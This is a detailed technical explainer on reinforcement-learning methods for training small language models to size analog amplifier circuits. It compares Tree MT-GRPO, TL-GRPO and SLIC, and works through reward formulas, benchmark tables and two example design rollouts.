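*MTDrive* (2026), a paper on autonomous driving, describes the same problem and gives each turn its own reward. It compares each turn with the same-numbered turn in the other rollouts. In the amplifier example, the first changes score 0.2 and 0.8, so they correctly get −1 and +1. Later turns are harder to compare fairly because they start from different circuits. A useless change to an almost finished amplifier can score higher than an excellent change to a broken one.

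Judging a change fairly requires comparing it with other changes to the same circuit after the same history. Two methods do this, but one needs far more resources than the other.

### Branching at every turn

Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents via Fine-Grained Reward Structure*, proposed a method that they call MT-GRPO. Xu and colleagues call it Tree MT-GRPO, and the longer name is clearer, since *When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) uses "MT-GRPO" for a method that gives every turn in a rollout the same advantage. Applied to circuits, the tree method works like this:

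1. The model proposes several changes to the starting circuit, and the simulator scores each result.
2. The GRPO formula compares these scores, which gives each change an intermediate advantage.
3. The model proposes the same number of changes to each of the new circuits, and the branching continues in this way. In the last turn, each branch gets only one change.
4. The GRPO formula compares the final circuits of all the branches, which gives each branch an outcome advantage.

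The method then adds these up. If I is a turn's intermediate advantage, O is the outcome advantage and K is the number of turns, the total for turn k is

Aₖ = Iₖ + α·Iₖ₊₁ + … + α^(K−1−k)·I_(K−1) + α^(K−k)·O

where α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later events count.

In a three-turn branch, for example, the first change might be bad (I = −1.0), the second good (I = 1.2) and the outcome fairly good (O = 0.8). With α at 0.5, the first turn's total is −1.0 + 0.6 + 0.2 = −0.2, so training makes the bad change slightly less likely. With α at 1, the total is −1.0 + 1.2 + 0.8 = 1.0, so the bad change gets credit for the later repair.

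Xu and colleagues used an α of 1 in their version, but they averaged each change's total over all the branches that followed it, so one lucky repair has less effect. They still object that the total mixes the effect of a change with the effects of later changes.

The bigger problem is the amount of computation. With three branches per turn, a four-turn task has 3³ = 27 complete rollouts, and an eight-turn task has 3⁷ = 2,187. Going from three branches to four raises the eight-turn figure to 16,384. Many rollouts share their early turns, so with three branches, a single four-turn training task requires simulating 3 + 9 + 27 + 27 = 66 designs, and a single eight-turn task requires 5,466.

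Wei and colleagues acknowledge that this rules the method out for long tasks. They also note that all rollouts in a group must have the same number of turns, which is awkward when one question needs a single search and another needs several.

Their own test had only two turns, and at that length the tree needs no more rollouts than ordinary GRPO. A seven-billion-parameter model searched Wikipedia in the first turn and answered a trivia question in the second. Tree MT-GRPO gave exactly the right answer 50 per cent of the time. Ordinary GRPO did so 33 per cent of the time when it combined the same information about the search with the final result in one reward. With a reward for the final answer alone, the model stopped using the search tool and got nothing right.

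Separating the turns helped a lot in that case, but the benefit may depend on the training method. For searches of up to four turns, Wei and colleagues switched to PPO, which has a second network that already helps to distinguish one part of a rollout from another. With PPO, adding separate rewards for each turn raised the average score only from 43.2 to 44.7 per cent.

### TL-GRPO: alternatives along a single rollout

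Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TL-GRPO*, found a much cheaper way to compare alternatives, and they tested it on analog circuit sizing. The researchers, from Fudan University, Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Chinese University of Hong Kong, posted the paper in January 2026. The name stands for turn-level GRPO, and the training goes as follows:

1. The model completes one ordinary rollout of up to five turns.
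2. The software cuts the rollout at the start of each turn. This gives up to five histories, the first with only the task and the starting circuit's results, the next with the first new design and its results as well, and so on.
3. For each history, the model writes eight alternative designs, and the simulator scores them.
4. The GRPO formula compares the eight designs with one another, and training uses the resulting advantages for all five turns.

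None of the alternatives leads to further turns, so the number of designs grows in proportion to the number of turns. Five turns need about 40 designs, the same as eight ordinary five-turn rollouts. A tree with eight branches at each turn would have 4,096 rollouts.

The method gives a turn no credit or blame for what happens in later turns. Li and colleagues argue that sizing doesn't need this because the goal is to find one good design, so only the best turn matters. Their model also writes out a value for every adjustable size in each turn, so a design gets the same score whenever the model proposes it. The method doesn't reward a poor design for helping the model find a better one, and they acknowledge that such a design can still be worth trying.

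### What TL-GRPO learned to size

The researchers trained Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, an open-weight model with 30 billion parameters. They collected 12 circuits, each with 10 to 38 adjustable values, and simulated them in Cadence's software with foundry transistor models. They used eight circuits for training (two amplifiers, a voltage regulator and five circuits from analog-to-digital converters) and kept the other four, all operational amplifiers, for testing.

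Twelve circuits are too few to train on directly, so the researchers varied the starting sizes and shifted the targets to make 10,000 training tasks. They made 100 tasks per circuit for testing.

Each performance figure gets a score between 0 and 1, and the reward is the geometric mean of these scores, which for four figures is the fourth root of their product. If three figures score 1 and the other scores 0.1, the geometric mean is 0.56, while the ordinary average is 0.78. Missing one target therefore lowers the reward more than it would lower a weighted figure of merit, and the reward is zero if any figure is far enough from its target.

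In one printed task, the model must choose 19 transistor widths for an amplifier, each between 0.9 and 9 micrometres. The amplifier must have a gain above 79.1 dB and use less than 17.8 microwatts. The starting design uses 6.3 microwatts, within the limit, but its gain is 64.6 dB and it scores 0. After the trained model's first turn, the gain is 68.5 dB and the score is 0.24.

In the tests, each method could simulate five designs per task and was scored on its best one. The table gives the average rewards. For models without circuit training, it shows the best result among the different ways of running them.

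| Method | Eight training circuits | Four held-out amplifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B before training | 0.47 | 0.10 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.53 | 0.20 |
| Bayesian optimization | 0.56 | 0.17 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.63 | 0.26 |
| GRPO on single turns | 0.83 | 0.21 |
| GRPO with one reward per rollout | 0.85 | 0.18 |
| TL-GRPO | 0.97 | 0.35 |

These are average rewards, so 0.97 doesn't mean that 97 per cent of the designs met their targets. Li and colleagues did not test any closed commercial models because their partners required them to keep the circuit data confidential.

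The fairest comparison is between TL-GRPO and GRPO with one reward per rollout, since both started from the same model and used about the same amount of sampling. TL-GRPO did better on all eight training circuits. The gap was widest on the voltage regulator, where TL-GRPO scored 0.97 and GRPO scored 0.61. On three of the converter circuits, both methods scored close to 1. This is good evidence that judging each turn separately helps.

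The comparison with Bayesian optimization is much weaker. Five simulations are barely enough for that method to get started, and the earlier studies typically allowed it a hundred or more. TL-GRPO's count also leaves out the simulations used in training. At up to 40 designs per task, one pass through 10,000 tasks could take 400,000 simulations. Li and colleagues defend the limit of five by arguing that simulating a complex circuit can take minutes or hours. That argument is reasonable for an engineer who already has a trained model.

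TL-GRPO's results on the four held-out amplifiers are less impressive than the average suggests. It scored 0.58 on one of them, about twice the next-best score. On the other three it averaged 0.28, compared with 0.27 for DeepSeek-V3.2, which had no circuit training. On one of those three, Bayesian optimization scored 0.36 and TL-GRPO 0.20. The four amplifiers also have similar netlists and differ mainly in their manufacturing process, so this is closer to a test on one unfamiliar topology than on four.

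The drop from 0.97 to 0.35 suggests that much of what the model learned was specific to the eight training circuits. Since it writes out complete sets of sizes, and each circuit's targets varied only within limits, it may have partly learned which sizes work for each circuit. This fits its results on the held-out amplifiers, where the average score rose sharply in the first turn and then stayed about level, although the best design so far kept improving with more attempts. SLIC's model instead changes the existing sizes by percentages, and its training rollouts continue from one of the alternatives the simulator has just scored.

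## What the SLIC model sees and does, with two amplifiers it sized

At each turn, the SLIC model reads a long prompt describing the circuit, the targets and the latest simulation results. It responds with its reasoning, followed by a list of edits. In the main experiments, the model has up to eight turns to meet all four targets, with a tolerance of 5 per cent.

### The prompt

A netlist contains everything a simulator needs, but a reader has to work out a lot from it, such as where one functional block ends and another begins. Xu and colleagues therefore rewrite the circuit in a format similar to XML, with tags marking each part of the text. Every component gets a numbered handle, such as @10, that stays the same from turn to turn. Separate sections list the components by type, their terminals and their connections.

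The model next sees a list of the values it may change, with the permitted range of lengths and widths. In the printed examples, this list also gives each transistor's role, such as input pair or current source. Transistors that have to match share their values. For instance, the two input transistors of an amplifier share one width and one length, so a single edit changes both.

Xu and colleagues explain why they chose this format, but they do not compare it with a plain netlist. Changing the format does not always help a small model. In *LLMs for Analog Circuit Design Continuum (ACDC)* (2025), which deals with grouping and placing transistors for layout, the small language model GPT-2 failed a toy problem with two representations of the data.

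The simulation results begin with the gain, power, bandwidth, phase margin and in-band peaking, which shows whether the gain has a large bump at some frequencies. Each transistor then has a line listing its size, voltages, current, transconductance and operating region. The model also receives its edits from the previous turn, but not its reasoning for them. Including that reasoning lowered the success rate in one test.

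### Relative edits

An edit consists of a direction, a handle, a value and a percentage. For example, "increase @27 l_MM4 50%" multiplies the length of transistor MM4 by 1.5. A response can contain any number of edits.

Percentages suit step-by-step work better than the full sets of sizes in TL-GRPO, because the model only has to list the sizes it is changing. They also work at any scale. In the first amplifier below, the initial channel lengths range from 70 nanometres to 20 micrometres. An increase of 50 per cent is a moderate change to any of them, whereas adding 100 nanometres would more than double the shortest and hardly affect the longest. For the same reason, a percentage edit means much the same thing in a different circuit or at a different technology node.

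The percentage cannot exceed 500, so one edit can make a value at most six times as large. Xu and colleagues chose this cap to keep any single edit from having too much effect, while still allowing big changes early. The cap limits increases much more than decreases, since a 99 per cent decrease divides a value by 100, and undoing that takes at least three increases.

The effects of edits to the same transistor also multiply. Making a transistor six times as wide and a hundredth as long raises its width-to-length ratio 600-fold, and the current with it. In both printed designs, the model made this pair of edits to several transistors in the first turn.

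### Four validity checks

The software checks each response in four ways:

1. **Format.** It rejects an edit that does not follow the template.
2. **Permission.** It rejects an edit to a component or value that is not on the list.
3. **Range.** It rejects an edit that would take a size outside the permitted range. With a minimum length of 45 nanometres, a 70-nanometre transistor cannot become 36 per cent shorter.
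4. **Simulation.** It treats the edits as invalid if the simulator cannot find a solution or returns a measurement that is not a finite number.

The first three checks run before the simulator, so a response that fails any of them is not simulated. During training, failing any of the four checks counts against the response.

A circuit can pass all these checks and still be useless as an amplifier, so SLIC also treats a design as invalid if its gain is 0 dB or less or its in-band peaking is above 6 dB. The model still receives whatever the simulator could measure, along with an error message if the gain is too low, and can try to repair the design in the next turn.

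### A folded-cascode amplifier

Xu and colleagues publish two successful rollouts by one version of the trained model. The first is a new task on a fully differential folded-cascode amplifier, a topology from the training set. The amplifier's two input transistors turn a voltage difference into a current difference, which passes into a second branch containing the output. Extra transistors in this branch, called cascodes, shield the current sources from changes in the output voltage. This gives the output a very high resistance, so a single stage can have a large gain.

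The circuit has 20 transistors and 31 adjustable values. Because of the matched pairs, the 11 transistors in the amplifier's core need only 12 values. The nine transistors that generate bias voltages have another 18, and the last value is a reference current.

| | Gain | Power | Bandwidth | Phase margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | at least 61.7 dB | at most 425.7 µW | at least 43.1 kHz | 30° to 90° |
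| Start | 25.0 dB | 14,349 µW | 111 kHz | −36° |
| After turn 1 | −21.9 dB | 23 µW | not measurable | unavailable |
| After turn 2 | 75.6 dB | 98 µW | 15 kHz | 42° |
| After turn 3 | 75.9 dB | 169 µW | 37 kHz | 52° |
| After turn 4 | 68.4 dB | 318 µW | 172 kHz | 56.4° |

The starting design meets only the bandwidth target. It uses about 34 times the permitted power, its gain is too small by a factor of 68, and its phase margin is negative, so it would oscillate with feedback. In the transistor listing, each input transistor carries 438 microamperes but the cascodes carry only 12 to 22 nanoamperes, so hardly any of the signal can reach the output. The core uses only about 1 of the 14.3 milliwatts, so most of the power probably goes to the bias circuits.

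In the first turn, the model made 22 edits. It cut the reference current by 95 per cent and made several bias transistors much narrower, which reduced the power to about a twentieth of the limit. It also raised the cascodes' width-to-length ratio 600-fold. Both changes dealt with real faults, but the resulting circuit did not amplify. Its gain was −21.9 dB, which means the output was about 8 per cent of the input.

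The likely reason is that the currents no longer balanced. Two current sources at the top of the circuit feed both the input transistors and the output branch. If they are set to supply more or less current than the other transistors draw, the voltages shift until a transistor leaves saturation. Changing 22 values at once makes it very hard to keep this balance.

The second turn's 23 edits restored it. The model made the top current sources five times as long and 30 per cent narrower, and quadrupled the width of the tail, the transistor that supplies the input pair's total current. Each top source then delivered 3.3 microamperes, of which 3.0 went to an input transistor and 0.3 to the output branch. The model also lengthened most transistors in the core, which raised the output resistance. The gain was now about 6,000, five times what the task required, but the bandwidth was a third of its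 target.

This is the trade-off between gain and bandwidth described earlier. With the transconductance fixed, cutting the output resistance to a fifth of its value would have brought the gain down to its target and raised the bandwidth to about 75 kilohertz. In the third turn, the model shortened the transistors to lower the resistance. The bandwidth rose by a factor of 2.5, but the gain did not fall. The current through each input transistor rose from 3.0 to 7.3 microamperes and its transconductance from 64 to 160 microsiemens, which made up for the lower resistance. Power consumption also rose, from 98 to 169 microwatts.

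The bandwidth was still too low, even with the tolerance. The model shortened the transistors again and raised the reference current by 15 per cent. This time the gain fell by 7.5 dB, and the bandwidth reached 172 kilohertz. The design met all four targets without using the tolerance, so the rollout ended.

The phase margin improved in the last two turns even though the amplifier got faster. Shorter transistors have less gate capacitance, and larger currents charge it faster, so the lag inside the amplifier probably moved to a higher frequency as well.

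The last step more than quadrupled the bandwidth, which needed to rise by only about a sixth, and almost doubled the power. An engineer might have gone back to look for a design that used less power, but the task required only a design within the limits.

### A current-mirror amplifier

The second rollout is on a held-out topology, a fully differential current-mirror amplifier with ten transistors. The currents from its input pair flow through two load transistors, and the output transistors copy those currents. The targets are a gain of at least 26.4 dB, power of at most 170.1 microwatts, a bandwidth of at least 1.25 megahertz and the same phase margin range as before.

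At the start, the circuit's gain was −123.2 dB, so less than a millionth of the signal got through. The model's first edits were again drastic, including a 600-fold increase in the load transistors' width-to-length ratio, but the gain only rose to −118.4 dB. In the second turn, the model partly reversed that change and made the input transistors six times as wide. The circuit then had a gain of 40.2 dB and a bandwidth of 6.9 megahertz, but it used 224 microwatts and had a phase margin of only 8.5 degrees.

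The model traded away the extra gain over the next two turns. It first cut the reference current by about 65 per cent and made the output transistors smaller, which lowered the power to 90 microwatts and raised the phase margin to 23.6 degrees. It then shrank nearly all the transistors again. The final design uses 78.8 microwatts and has a gain of 28.4 dB, a bandwidth of 10.2 megahertz and a phase margin of 46.8 degrees.

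In both rollouts, the model recovered from an invalid design and then adjusted a working one. A model that had only memorized good sizes for its training circuits could not have done this on the second amplifier.

### Is the written reasoning correct?

Xu and colleagues present readable reasoning as an advantage over numerical search. They write that people can understand, inspect and refine the model's decisions, instead of treating them as "opaque black-box outputs". They print the model's responses as generated, mistakes included, so readers can compare the reasoning with the simulation results.

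Some of the model's diagnoses are correct. In the first amplifier, it identified a very wide transistor that was acting as a resistor instead of a current source, and the simulation showed that transistor deep in triode. It also correctly diagnosed a similar problem in the second amplifier's output transistors.

It was less reliable at converting decibels. The model converted −21.9 dB to a gain of 0.219 instead of 0.08. It converted −118.4 dB to 0.118, which is about 100,000 times too high. It also said that the gain's polarity was wrong, although decibels don't indicate polarity. These mistakes probably did little harm, because in both cases the model still concluded that it had to restore the gain.

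Sometimes the model's edits did not match its stated aim. In the first turn on the folded-cascode amplifier, it wrote that the input pair needed more transconductance. It then made those transistors 70 per cent narrower and three times as long, which cuts their width-to-length ratio by 90 per cent and lowers their transconductance. In the next turn it wrote that it would make the pair stronger, but it doubled both width and length, which leaves the ratio unchanged.

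The last turn on the current-mirror amplifier is a more serious case, because the edits worked and the explanation sounds plausible. In the model's explanation, high output resistance lowered the phase margin by making the gain too high and causing too much lag at the frequency where the gain falls to one. But lowering the resistance reduces gain and increases bandwidth in equal proportion, so this frequency hardly changes. Gain multiplied by bandwidth, a rough estimate of the frequency, fell only from about 310 to 268 megahertz. By the first-order formula for phase margin, that drop would add about 3 degrees, but the actual increase was 23.

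The model's edits were suitable, but its explanation for them was wrong. Transistor size is the better explanation. The edits halved the width of one pair of output transistors and made them 40 per cent shorter, which reduced their gate area by 70 per cent. Smaller gates have less capacitance to charge, so the circuit's second lag would begin at a higher frequency.

The reasoning can also leave out details an engineer would want to know. After the second turn on the folded-cascode amplifier, the tail transistor had 6 millivolts across it and needed 82 to be in saturation. The simulator also labelled a pair of cascodes as cut off. The printed part of the model's next response mentions neither problem. Transistors can still amplify at very low currents, so the cascodes may have been fine. The tail is more worrying, because it is supposed to hold the input pair's total current steady so that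 the amplifier doesn't respond to voltage changes common to both inputs. None of the four targets measures how well the amplifier rejects those changes.

Two rollouts are too few to show how often such mistakes occur. Xu and colleagues compared responses from differently trained versions of the model for length, structure and signs of hesitation, but not for whether the statements about the circuits were true.

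The claim that SLIC is interpretable therefore holds for the model's edits but is doubtful for the reasons it gives. An engineer can see exactly what the model changed, which is more insight than a neural network like AutoCkt's gives into the purpose of its changes. The simulator will also catch a design that misses its targets, whatever the model wrote. But when the model makes 20 or more edits in a turn, the simulation shows only their combined effect, so it cannot confirm the reason given for any one of them.

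This matters most for another use Xu and colleagues suggest, helping students learn to design circuits on their own computers. A student who believed the model's account of phase margin would learn a false rule from a successful design. Training does not correct such errors directly, because the reward depends on the simulated circuit, not the explanation. When a set of edits scores well, training makes the whole response more likely, including any mistaken reasoning in it.

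## How SLIC trains a small model

SLIC first uses supervised fine-tuning to teach the small model to imitate a much larger language model's edits to circuits. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the small model proposes its own edits and training adjusts it according to the simulator's results.

SLIC uses fine-tuning before reinforcement learning because Qwen3.5-4B is initially poor at the task. Before fine-tuning, it solved only about 2 per cent of new tasks on the 35 training topologies. Reinforcement learning strengthens good edits that a model already makes, and at this stage Qwen3.5-4B makes very few.

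### Choosing the targets afterwards

Each example for imitation needs a circuit, a set of targets and an edit that helps to reach those targets. Xu and colleagues had no collection of such examples. If they had picked targets and asked a strong model to meet them, some targets would have been impossible for the circuit, and a rollout that misses its targets doesn't show how to meet them.

The researchers had DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash improve circuits over several turns without giving it explicit targets. After each rollout, they rewrote the task so that its targets were the best set of performance figures the model had reached. Suppose the best design in a rollout has a gain of 48 dB, a bandwidth of 2 megahertz and a power consumption of 210 microwatts. The rewritten task requires at least 48 dB, at least 2 megahertz and at most 210 microwatts. The rollout becomes a successful example, and the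 targets are known to be achievable.

This trick, called hindsight relabelling, comes from research on robots. Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017) explain it in *Hindsight Experience Replay* with a hockey shot that passes to the right of the net. The shot would have scored if the net had been further to the right, so the player can still learn something about aiming from it.

The researchers first tried the idea on a puzzle in which a program has to turn one string of bits into another by flipping one bit at a time. The program gets the same penalty at every step until the strings match. With more than 40 bits, it practically never finds a match by chance, so it has nothing to learn from. A standard learning method solved the puzzle with up to 13 bits. When they also replayed each attempt as if the string it had reached were the goal, the same method solved it with up to 50.

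Relabelling works only if the goal does not affect how the world responds to an action. Circuits meet this condition because the simulator returns the same gain for a design whatever the target was.

Andrychowicz and colleagues applied relabelling during reinforcement learning, but SLIC applies it only to the examples for imitation. The larger model had no targets when it chose the edits in these examples, so the small model can learn from them how to improve an amplifier, but probably not much about giving up spare gain to reach a required bandwidth. It has to learn that later, from the simulator.

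### Imitating the useful turns

Xu and colleagues kept only the turns in which the larger model made valid edits that improved the circuit. Each became a separate example, so a successful repair could stay in the data even if the mistake before it was removed. The final set has 6,981 examples from 1,568 rollouts (about 4.5 per rollout) and covers all 35 training topologies.

The researchers trained on 6,233 of the examples and held back the other 748 for testing. They kept all the turns from each rollout in the same group because neighbouring turns contain nearly the same circuit, and training on one and testing on the next would have made the test too easy.

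The model went through the training examples four times in batches of eight, for a total of about 3,100 updates on eight Nvidia H100 processors. Afterwards, it solved about a quarter of the new tasks on the training topologies, fewer than the larger model it had imitated.

The need for a strong teacher complicates Xu's claim, quoted by Zewe, that engineers can train a small model "using their own confidential data". Reinforcement learning needs only the small model and a simulator, both of which a company can run on its own computers. Making new examples for imitation also takes a strong model, and sending confidential circuits to a hosted one would expose the data that SLIC is supposed to protect. The company could run DeepSeek's open weights itself, but that requires far more hardware than a laptop. It could also skip this stage and start with a model that someone else had fine-tuned on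 public transistor models. Xu and colleagues did not face the problem because they trained only on public transistor models.

### A score for each target

During reinforcement learning, the model writes eight alternative responses at every turn. Software applies the edits in each response to a copy of the circuit, the simulator measures the results, and a formula converts the measurements into a reward.

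The formula starts with a score between 0 and 1 for each specification:

gain score = measured gain / target gain

bandwidth score = measured bandwidth / target bandwidth

power score = power limit / measured power

phase-margin score = 1 inside the permitted range, 0 outside it

The first three scores are capped at 1, so a circuit can't make up for low gain with extra bandwidth. A tiny constant added to the top and bottom of each fraction prevents division by zero. If a working amplifier misses any of its targets, its reward is the average of the four scores.

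These scores penalize low gain much less than excess power. The folded-cascode amplifier described earlier started with amplification 68 times too low, but its gain score was 0.41 because the formula divides decibels (25.0 by 61.7). Its power was 34 times too high, and its power score was only 0.03.

Phase margin receives no partial credit. When the model raised the current-mirror amplifier's phase margin from 8.5 to 23.6 degrees, the phase-margin score stayed at 0 because the range began at 30 degrees. The circuit's reward rose from 0.69 to 0.75 in that turn only because its power came within the limit.

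A graded reward like this guides the model long before it succeeds, but it can reward the wrong thing. A circuit that meets three targets and fails completely on the fourth can still score 0.75. Andrychowicz and colleagues found that their robots learned better from a plain success-or-failure signal, combined with relabelling, than from graded rewards, and suggest that graded rewards often only approximate the real objective. SLIC reduces this risk by giving every successful design a higher reward than any unsuccessful one.

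### Circuits that do not amplify

A plain average would also reward circuits that don't work. After the model's first turn on the folded-cascode amplifier, the circuit used only 23 microwatts, well within its limit of 425.7, because it had stopped working. Its full score for power would have given it an average of 0.25, even with zero for everything else.

SLIC therefore also applies its two validity conditions for amplifiers, on gain and in-band peaking, to the reward. Xu and colleagues call them domain-validity gates. If the gain is 0 dB or less, the circuit gets no credit for power, bandwidth or phase margin. When it is below 0 dB, the reward is

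10^((gain − target gain) / 20)

with both gains in decibels. This is the circuit's actual amplification divided by the amplification the task requires. At −21.9 dB, the output is 0.08 times the input, and the target of 61.7 dB means about 1,216 times, so the reward is about 0.00007. The number is tiny, but it still ranks a nearly working circuit above a completely dead one.

If the in-band peaking is above 6 dB, the circuit gets no credit for gain, bandwidth or phase margin, because a distorted response can make all three misleading. It can still get credit for power, which the simulator calculates from the steady currents, so its reward can reach 0.25.

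If the simulator returns too little to calculate any reward, or the software has already rejected the edits, the formula assigns −0.1.

There is a more general reason to withhold credit in this way. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) found that when language models were trained on several rewards at once and one objective was much easier than the others, the model often concentrated on it, even when the researchers gave the harder ones more weight. It helped to give the easy reward only after the hard one had passed a threshold.

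SLIC's threshold for gain is low, so an amplifier with 1 dB of gain could score about 0.75 on a task that requires 61.7 dB by meeting its other three targets. The prompt partly offsets this with the instruction "Prioritize gain first". For a harder set of tasks, Xu and colleagues also tried a stricter version that withholds the easier rewards until the gain is within 5 per cent of its target.

### A bonus for exceeding the targets

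With the 5 per cent tolerance, a design still counts as successful if its gain and bandwidth are up to 5 per cent below target and its power is up to 5 per cent above. A phase-margin range of 30 to 90 degrees widens to 28.5 to 91.5 degrees.

The 5 per cent tolerance is looser for gain than it sounds, because it applies to the figure in decibels. A design with a target of 61.7 dB can succeed with 58.6 dB, which is 30 per cent less amplification.

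If every success received a reward of 1, the model would learn nothing from a group of eight successful designs. Where DAPO would discard such a group, SLIC adds a bonus for headroom, the amount by which a design exceeds its targets:

reward = 1 + 0.5 × (average of four headroom scores)

For gain, bandwidth and power, the headroom score is

z = (u + 0.05) / 1.05

where u is the fraction by which the design beats its target, such as 0.2 for a bandwidth 20 per cent above the minimum or a power 20 per cent below the maximum. The formula limits z to between 0 and 1. A design at the very edge of the tolerance gets 0, and one that beats the target by 100 per cent gets 1. For phase margin, z is highest in the middle of the range. With a range of 30 to 90 degrees, it is

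z = 1 − |phase margin − 60°| / 31.5°

Successful designs therefore score between 1 and 1.5. The formula caps the scores of unsuccessful designs below 1, but the cap should seldom matter because the four scores can average 1 only if the circuit meets every target.

In practice, the headroom bonus is easiest to earn through bandwidth, because doubling the bandwidth earns the full score and amplifier designs often have more than they need. A design would need a gain of 123.4 dB, or about 1.5 million times amplification, to earn the full score for gain on the folded-cascode task. No circuit can earn the full score for power, because it would have to run without using any power.

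Xu and colleagues also expect the headroom to make designs more robust, since a circuit that beats its targets can lose some performance and still meet them.

### The folded-cascode rollout in numbers

These formulas give the rewards below when applied to the simulator's measurements of the folded-cascode amplifier. The four middle columns of the last row contain the headroom scores.

| | Gain | Power | Bandwidth | Phase margin | Reward |
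|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.41 | 0.03 | 1 | 0 | 0.36 |
| After turn 1 | – | – | – | – | 0.00007 |
| After turn 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.35 | 1 | 0.84 |
| After turn 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.86 | 1 | 0.96 |
| After turn 4 (success) | 0.15 | 0.29 | 1 | 0.89 | 1.29 |

The starting circuit meets only the bandwidth target, which accounts for most of its 0.36 reward. After the second turn, the bandwidth is 15 kilohertz against a target of 43.1, so the reward is (1 + 1 + 0.35 + 1)/4 = 0.84. In the next turn, the bandwidth rises to 37 kilohertz and the reward to 0.96.

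The final gain of 68.4 dB is 10.9 per cent above its target, which gives a headroom score of (0.109 + 0.05)/1.05 = 0.15. The power is 25.3 per cent below its limit, for a score of 0.29. Bandwidth is four times its target and gets the maximum score of 1. The phase margin of 56.4 degrees is 3.6 degrees from the middle of its range, for a score of 0.89. The four scores average 0.58, and adding half of that to 1 gives 1.29.

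The reward rises sharply when a design goes from failing to succeeding. If the third design had reached 40.9 kilohertz, just outside the tolerance, its reward would have been 0.99. At 41 kilohertz, with everything else unchanged, it would have succeeded, and its spare gain and power would have raised the reward to 1.20.

### Why SLIC scores validity separately

Invalid edits are a problem when GRPO divides by the standard deviation of a group's rewards. Their reward of −0.1 is usually far from the rewards of the valid designs, so it inflates the standard deviation, and dividing by it shrinks the differences among the valid designs' rewards.

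SLIC avoids this by making two comparisons. It gives every candidate a validity label, 1 or 0, and compares the labels across the whole group. It compares performance rewards only among the candidates that have them. A candidate's advantage is the equally weighted sum of the two results. A candidate without usable measurements gets 0 for the performance part, so its advantage depends only on the validity comparison.

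The table shows the effect on a made-up group of four candidates.

| Candidate | Reward | Advantage, one comparison | Advantage, two comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid edit | −0.1 | −1.73 | −1.73 |
| Weakest valid design | 0.80 | 0.45 | −0.65 |
| Middle valid design | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Best valid design | 0.90 | 0.70 | 1.80 |

With one comparison, all three valid designs get similar positive advantages, so training reinforces the weakest almost as strongly as the best. With two, each valid design gets 0.577 for validity. For performance, they get −1.225, 0 and 1.225, from weakest to best. The weakest design's advantage is now negative, and the gap between its advantage and the best design's is ten times as wide.

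With eight candidates, a valid design always gets a higher advantage than an invalid edit, provided that every valid design has a performance reward. This holds even in the worst case, where one valid design is much worse than the others and the others are all equally good.

The reward of −0.1 does not affect these calculations. It matters only in versions of SLIC that make a single comparison, which Xu and colleagues trained to measure the effect of the change.

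They took the principle from GDPO, a training method from Nvidia. Liu and colleagues illustrate the problem with two answers and two rewards, where each reward is either 0 or 1. If one answer earns neither reward and the other earns one, the totals are 0 and 1. If the better answer earns both, the totals are 0 and 2. GRPO produces the same advantages in both cases, about −0.71 and 0.71, although the better answer earns twice as much in the second case. Comparing the answers on each reward separately and then adding the results gives about −1.41 and 1.41 in the second case.

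GDPO did better than ordinary GRPO on tool use, mathematics and programming. In the mathematics experiment, accuracy began to fall after about 400 training steps under GRPO but kept improving under GDPO.

SLIC uses only part of this idea. It separates validity from performance, but it still averages gain, power, bandwidth and phase margin into one reward before comparing candidates. Two designs with the same average get the same performance advantage, even if one has too little gain and the other uses too much power.

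### Reward-Guided Rollout Steering

The eight candidates at a turn all respond to the same prompt, which makes the comparison fair. To reach the next turn, SLIC has to continue from one of them. Its procedure for doing so, Reward-Guided Rollout Steering (RGRS), works as follows:

1. The model receives the task, the current circuit and its simulation results, along with the edits from the previous turn. It writes eight candidate responses.
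2. The software checks each response. The simulator evaluates the edits that pass the checks, and every candidate gets a validity label and a reward.
3. The software stores all eight candidates for training.
4. It makes a list of the valid candidates. If there are none, the list contains all eight.
5. It chooses one candidate from the list, and that candidate's circuit becomes the current circuit.
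6. If this circuit meets all the targets, the rollout ends. Otherwise, the procedure returns to step 1, for up to eight turns.
7. The software calculates the advantages within each group of eight, and training updates the model using all the stored candidates.

An eight-turn rollout therefore requires at most 64 candidates, while Tree MT-GRPO would need 5,466 even with only three branches per turn. TL-GRPO needs about as few candidates as RGRS, but it generates alternatives only after completing a rollout, whereas RGRS generates them first and continues the rollout from one of them.

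Like TL-GRPO, RGRS gives an edit no credit for improvements that it makes possible in later turns. The first edit to the folded-cascode amplifier may have made such an improvement possible, since the reward fell from 0.36 to almost nothing and then rose to 0.84 in the next turn. Training would have reinforced that edit if the seven alternatives were even worse, but discouraged it if even a few of them had kept the amplifier working.

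Xu and colleagues prefer this local judgement because each turn changes many sizes at once, so it is important to link those changes to that turn's result.

### Random, greedy and softmax selection

Step 5 has three versions, and Xu and colleagues trained a separate model with each. SLIC-Random gives every valid candidate the same chance, and SLIC-Greedy always takes the one with the highest reward. SLIC-Softmax makes better candidates more likely without ruling out the others. It chooses a candidate with reward r with a probability proportional to

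exp(r / τ)

where τ, the temperature, sets how strongly the choice favours high rewards. Suppose three valid candidates have rewards of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. With a temperature of 0.2, their chances are 9, 24 and 67 per cent. With a temperature of 1, they are 27, 33 and 40 per cent, which is not far from an equal choice. The paper does not report the temperature, so it is unclear how much SLIC-Softmax differs from SLIC-Random in practice. When none of the eight candidates is valid, all three versions choose at random.

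The argument for favouring good candidates comes from game-playing programs such as AlphaZero. These programs search through many moves to find a better one than they would have played without searching, then train on the result. Choosing the best of eight edits is a small search of the same kind.

But greedy selection also changes which circuits the model trains on. In the tests, the model writes only one response per turn and has to continue from it, even if it is poor. With greedy selection, every later turn in training starts from the best of eight attempts, so the model gets less practice at repairing its own mediocre designs. Random selection gives it circuits much more like those in the tests, except that it removes invalid edits whenever a valid one is available.

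The versions also differ in when a rollout ends. A successful design always has the highest reward, so SLIC-Greedy stops as soon as one candidate succeeds. SLIC-Random picks the next design at random, so if one of eight valid candidates succeeds, the rollout has only a one-in-eight chance of stopping there. Otherwise, the model gets more practice on an unfinished circuit, and the successful candidate still counts in training.

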